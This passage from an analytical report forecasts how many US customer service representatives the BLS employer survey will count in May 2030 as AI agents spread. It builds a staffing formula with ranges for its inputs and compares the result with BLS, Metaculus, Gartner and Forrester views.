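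The projection isn't quite a trend without AI, because BLS has made some adjustments for AI in office and administrative work, the group that includes support. Recent history gives a rougher baseline. In the American employer survey, support employment fell by about 0.5% a year between 2019 and 2023, then by 4.6% in the year to May 2024. Generative AI can explain only part of the later drop. A yearly loss of between zero and 3% without further AI seems defensible.

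The next step is to estimate each term of the staffing formula as a range: the share of handling time that AI takes over, the work that comes back, growth in contacts, and oversight. The growth term should include only the extra contacts that AI itself brings in. The trend without AI already includes any other rise in contacts, so counting it again in the formula would lead to a forecast of too many jobs.

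Forecasts should also separate what AI can do from when firms adopt it. Exposure scores don't help forecast adoption. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) warns that its categories don't estimate the probability of adoption, and that the theoretical scores behind them assume AI no better than that of mid-2023.

BLS has a mixed record of judging how fast a new technology will affect jobs. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes how BLS treated workers who developed photographs. Digital cameras were already replacing film, so BLS adjusted its model and projected a 23.6% fall in employment between 2004 and 2014. Employment fell 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS made no adjustment for truck drivers because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay self-driving vehicles. The number of drivers grew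 from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

Telemarketers are closer to support workers. BLS projected in 2010 that their number would grow by 7% over the decade, but it fell by almost half (Atalay, 2020, *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*). BLS's projections were therefore fairly accurate for truck drivers but too high for the other two occupations, which both shrank.

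Finally, the forecast needs a dataset and a date. The natural choice for the United States is the Bureau of Labor Statistics employer survey, which has a known publication schedule and a small sampling error. However, it is slow to show changes because each estimate combines six rounds of answers collected over three years, so the average answer is 15 months old. If support workers' share of jobs were falling by 10% a year, the published count could be about a tenth too high.

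The forecaster should also say in advance how the forecast will treat changes in job categories, because workers whose jobs are renamed drop out of the count. No rule can fully correct for that, but a forecast can at least specify the 2025 definition of the occupation.

### American support jobs in May 2030

Suppose the question is how many customer service representatives the BLS employer survey will count in the United States in May 2030. The starting point is the May 2025 count of 2,595,750. A simple model is

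jobs in 2030 = 2,595,750 × (1 + b)⁵ × (1 − A × C × J)

Here b is the yearly change without further AI. A is the share of support work at employers that have deployed a customer-facing AI agent since May 2025, and C is the cut in hours at those employers. J is the share of the saved hours that employers use to cut jobs rather than to shorten queues or lengthen conversations.

The values of C come from the invented centre with no growth in contacts. The low value is for the modest AI agent, which takes 50 contacts, and the middle value is for one that takes 80. In both cases, a fifth of customers come back. The high value is for an agent that takes 90 contacts, with a tenth of customers coming back. The other ranges are judgements. For adoption, 21% of support leaders told Gartner in mid-2026 that they had cut staff because of AI, and 45% reported a hiring freeze. In the last column, one input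 changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low effect | Middle | High effect | Jobs in May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly change without further AI (b) | 0% | −1.5% | −3% | 2.19 to 1.88 million |
| Support work at employers using an AI agent (A) | 30% | 50% | 80% | 2.18 to 1.80 million |
| Cut in hours at those employers (C) | 16% | 42% | 67% | 2.26 to 1.80 million |
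| Saved hours turned into fewer jobs (J) | 50% | 75% | 100% | 2.15 to 1.90 million |

With every input at its middle value, the count falls by 22% to about 2.03 million, almost exactly where it would be if the latest yearly decline of 4.8% continued. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't test the model, because the middle values are guesses.

With every input at its low-effect end, the forecast is 2.53 million jobs, and with every input at its high-effect end, it is 1.03 million. All four inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction, but adoption and the cut in hours probably move together somewhat, because better software cuts more hours and more firms buy it. Allowing for both points, there is about an 80% chance that the number of jobs will be between 1.6 and 2.4 million, a fall of 8% to 38%.

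Uncertainty about the cut in hours widens this range the most. Varying it alone moves the result by 460,000 jobs, compared with 380,000 for adoption, 310,000 for the trend without AI and 250,000 for what firms do with the saved hours. Better evidence on which contacts AI agents finish would therefore narrow the forecast more than another survey of how many firms have bought them.

The range is wide but excludes some published views. If BLS's projected decline to 2035 were spread evenly, the survey count would be about 2.53 million in 2030, above the top of the range. If the 49% of current jobs that Forrester expects to go by 2030 were all net losses, about 1.3 million would remain, below the bottom. Employment in photograph processing, whose technology became obsolete, fell by an average of a little over 10% a year between 2004 and 2014. Five years at that pace would leave 1.5 million support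 workers, close to the bottom of the range.

One common rule for scoring an 80% range adds its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and a lower score is better. If the count turns out to be 2.3 million, a range from 1.6 to 2.4 million scores 0.8, while a narrower range from 2.45 to 2.6 million scores 0.15 plus 1.5, or 1.65. If the count is 2.5 million, the narrower range scores 0.15 and the wider one 1.8. Including the width penalizes forecasters who protect themselves with a range so wide that nothing could fall outside it.

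One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so earlier checks help. One such check is the May 2026 count, which BLS should publish in spring 2027. It would be about 2.47 million if the 4.8% decline continued.

### What forecasters have published

BLS is the only source with a long record to check. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that, for 2014 to 2024, BLS was right 86% of the time about whether an occupational group would grow or shrink. BLS also compared its projections with a naive forecast, which assumes that every occupation keeps its share of total employment. The BLS projections were closer for 475 of 820 detailed occupations, but their total error was only 7% smaller. For the broad group of office and administrative jobs, their error was 30% smaller, probably because these jobs had long been in decline.

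Atalay found that BLS projections accounted for 25.6% of the variation in occupations' growth between 2010 and 2019. Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities accounted for 18.5%, and the two together for just over a third. An automation score can therefore improve a conventional projection of which occupations will shrink relative to others. But Atalay fitted the weights on the two measures to the same decade he was explaining, so the combination hasn't yet passed a test on new data. The automation score would also add little to a forecast for customer support, because support's score of 0.55 was near the middle.

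The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) suggests paying attention to "the direction and relative size of projected changes". BLS projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall 5.3% by 2035, similar to the falls for bookkeeping clerks (5.6%) and general office clerks (6.0%). It projects much steeper falls for some other office jobs, including order clerks (17.5%) and data entry keyers (25.5%), but not for support.

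Forecasting platforms offer less on customer support than one might expect. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* covers 15 occupations, but support is not among them, although it is large, exposed to AI and often in the news. The hub combines predictions from volunteers and five paid forecasters with strong records into a median that gives more weight to recent predictions. It settles its questions about occupations with the BLS employer survey, using the 2025 definitions, which is close to the procedure above and means that the forecasts can be proved wrong.

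On 5 December 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that total American employment would be 0.9% lower in 2030 than in 2025 and 2.2% lower in 2035. Among the 15 occupations, software developers had the largest median decline, at 6.7% by 2030 and 10.4% by 2035. Sales representatives for services, the occupation closest to customer support, had median declines of 2.3% and 8.8%. Forecasters were very uncertain about the 8.8% figure, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from a 27% loss to a 3% gain.

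American support employment fell by 9% in the two years to May 2025, a larger fall than the median forecast for any of the 15 occupations over five years. Either support is a special case, which is plausible because offshoring and high attrition make its jobs unusually easy to cut, or the forecasts are too cautious. The forecasts will deserve more confidence once somebody asks the same question about support and can compare the answer with the survey.

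Metaculus also asked what would happen to total employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. The median forecast was a gain of 0.9% by 2030, 1.8 points higher than the main forecast, and a gain of 0.7% by 2035, 2.9 points higher. The gap is only a rough estimate of how much forecasters think further AI progress will affect employment, because different people answered the two questions. A similar pair of questions about customer support would separate the expected effects of future capability from those of today's software.

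Some of the paid forecasters on Metaculus describe a pattern like the bend in the invented centre. One expects job losses to be limited until 2030 because people will remain essential to part of the work in some jobs, but expects AI to have improved so much by 2035 that this no longer protects them. Another notes that photograph processing took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to lose half its workers even though its technology was almost obsolete, and concludes that displacement can be surprisingly slow. BLS's economists use the same occupation as an example of a fast decline that they saw coming. Since people can describe the same decline as slow or fast, forecasts are clearer when they give numbers.

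Expert surveys about customer support mostly poll the managers who run it. Gartner's 2025 and 2026 surveys asked what those managers had done or planned, not how many people they expected to employ in a given year, so their answers can't be scored as employment forecasts. Forrester's projection of 350,000 fewer American support workers by 2031 is more useful. Subtracting that from the 2025 count leaves about 2.25 million, well inside the range above.

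### Signs that arrive before the official count

BLS will probably publish the May 2030 count in spring 2031, and much of it will reflect staffing in 2028 and 2029. Several other measures would change sooner.

The average handling time of contacts that still reach people is one of the best indicators of how a more capable AI agent will affect staff hours. In the invented centre, leaving aside customers who come back, this average rises from 9 minutes to 15 as the AI agent takes over the easy contacts, then stays at 15 as it takes over hard ones. If the average rises as automation grows, this suggests that the easy contacts are leaving and that hours will fall slowly. If automation keeps growing but the average stops rising, the AI agent may have reached the hard contacts, and hours may have begun to fall steeply. An assist tool that shortens the remaining calls would also stop the average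 rising, so a firm should also check how long the contacts that AI now finishes used to take.

Repeat contacts matter more as AI agents improve. When the AI agent takes 50 contacts, reducing the repeat rate (the share of its customers who contact support again) from 20% to 10% cuts staff hours by a further 5 percentage points. When it takes 90 contacts, the same improvement cuts them by a further 15 points. The AI agent's repeat rate is useful only when compared with the rate for similar customers whom a person served from the start.

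Entry-level hiring falls faster than headcount. In the hypothetical centre's first year, entry-level hiring fell by 27% while staff fell by 7.8%. Payroll records for young support workers would show such a drop within months, but the BLS figure of 289,500 openings a year would not, because it is a projection.

Outsourcers' accounts are also informative, especially their headcount and revenue per worker. If headcount falls while revenue holds up, the outsourcer is probably doing the same work with fewer people. If both fall together, clients may have taken the work elsewhere or automated it themselves. Falling prices can also reduce revenue, so an outsourcer may have replaced workers even if its revenue per worker hasn't risen.

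Outsourcers' own figures for savings differ widely. Revelio Labs reports that Teleperformance, now called TP, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions, a little over €300 for each of its nearly 490,000 employees. Investors can check whether TP meets that target. The chief executive of TaskUs, another outsourcer, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, but that is a claim about what is possible, not a target.

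Announcements of AI layoffs are weaker signs, because companies choose when to credit AI. Containment rates become more misleading as agents become more capable, because the hours saved depend on which contacts the agents handle. Ten more points of containment save 4% of the hours if the added contacts are easy and 12% if they are hard. National unemployment rates change too little to be useful when one occupation shrinks, even in the Philippines.

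Meng and Chen recommend that studies tracking employment also publish how many hours of work in each occupation are done with AI. For customer support, these studies would also need to count the chats that AI agents finish alone and estimate how long people would have spent on them.

### If AI can do the whole job

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, object that forecasts built from separate tasks rely on an outdated assumption that software takes over some tasks and the worker keeps the job by coordinating the rest. An AI agent can be given a goal, plan the steps, use the tools and deliver finished work, so it takes over the coordination too. In their hypothetical example, software does a bookkeeper's monthly accounts at 80% of a person's quality, and one human reviewer catches the errors of fifty such systems. An employer would then have little reason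 to give the bookkeepers other tasks, and would eliminate the role and keep a small team for exceptions.

The objection is strong against methods that add up exposed tasks, but weaker against the staffing formula, which counts whole contacts that AI finishes. In that formula, an AI agent that can do the entire job takes over all the handling time. If the invented centre had one reviewer for every fifty such systems, each doing one worker's job, oversight would take 2% of the original hours. If the reviewers fix every error within that time, 98% of the human work disappears. If "80% of the quality" means that people must redo a fifth of the work, and contacts grow by 10%, then 24% of the hours remain (1.1 × 0.20 + 0.02). The formula still works, and its result depends on how much human work is needed to fix the errors.

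Gupta and Kumar also make their own forecast. They score each task by multiplying AI's capability, the portion of the task it can finish without handing back to a person, and the share of firms that have adopted AI by a given year. They model adoption with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Their estimates of its steepness range from 0.25, based on a McKinsey survey, to about 2.1, based on a Gartner projection. With their other settings unchanged, the two estimates give 45% and 73% adoption in New York in 2027. So a forecast that assumes very capable AI still needs evidence on adoption.

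The objection weakens the ranges more than the formula. If AI can write software well enough to connect itself to old billing and warehouse systems, the delays that held firms back in 2025 are a poor guide to 2029. Adoption and capability would then rise together, and the bottom of the range for 2030 should be lower than 1.6 million. The trend without AI would also lose its meaning if AI changed most other jobs at the same time, because firms' demand for support, the supply of workers and wages would all change.

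In that case, a forecast for support would depend mainly on how many customers insist on talking to a person and how many countries give them the right to. Benchmarks can't measure how many will insist, but firms that already let customers choose between an AI agent and a person could measure it now.
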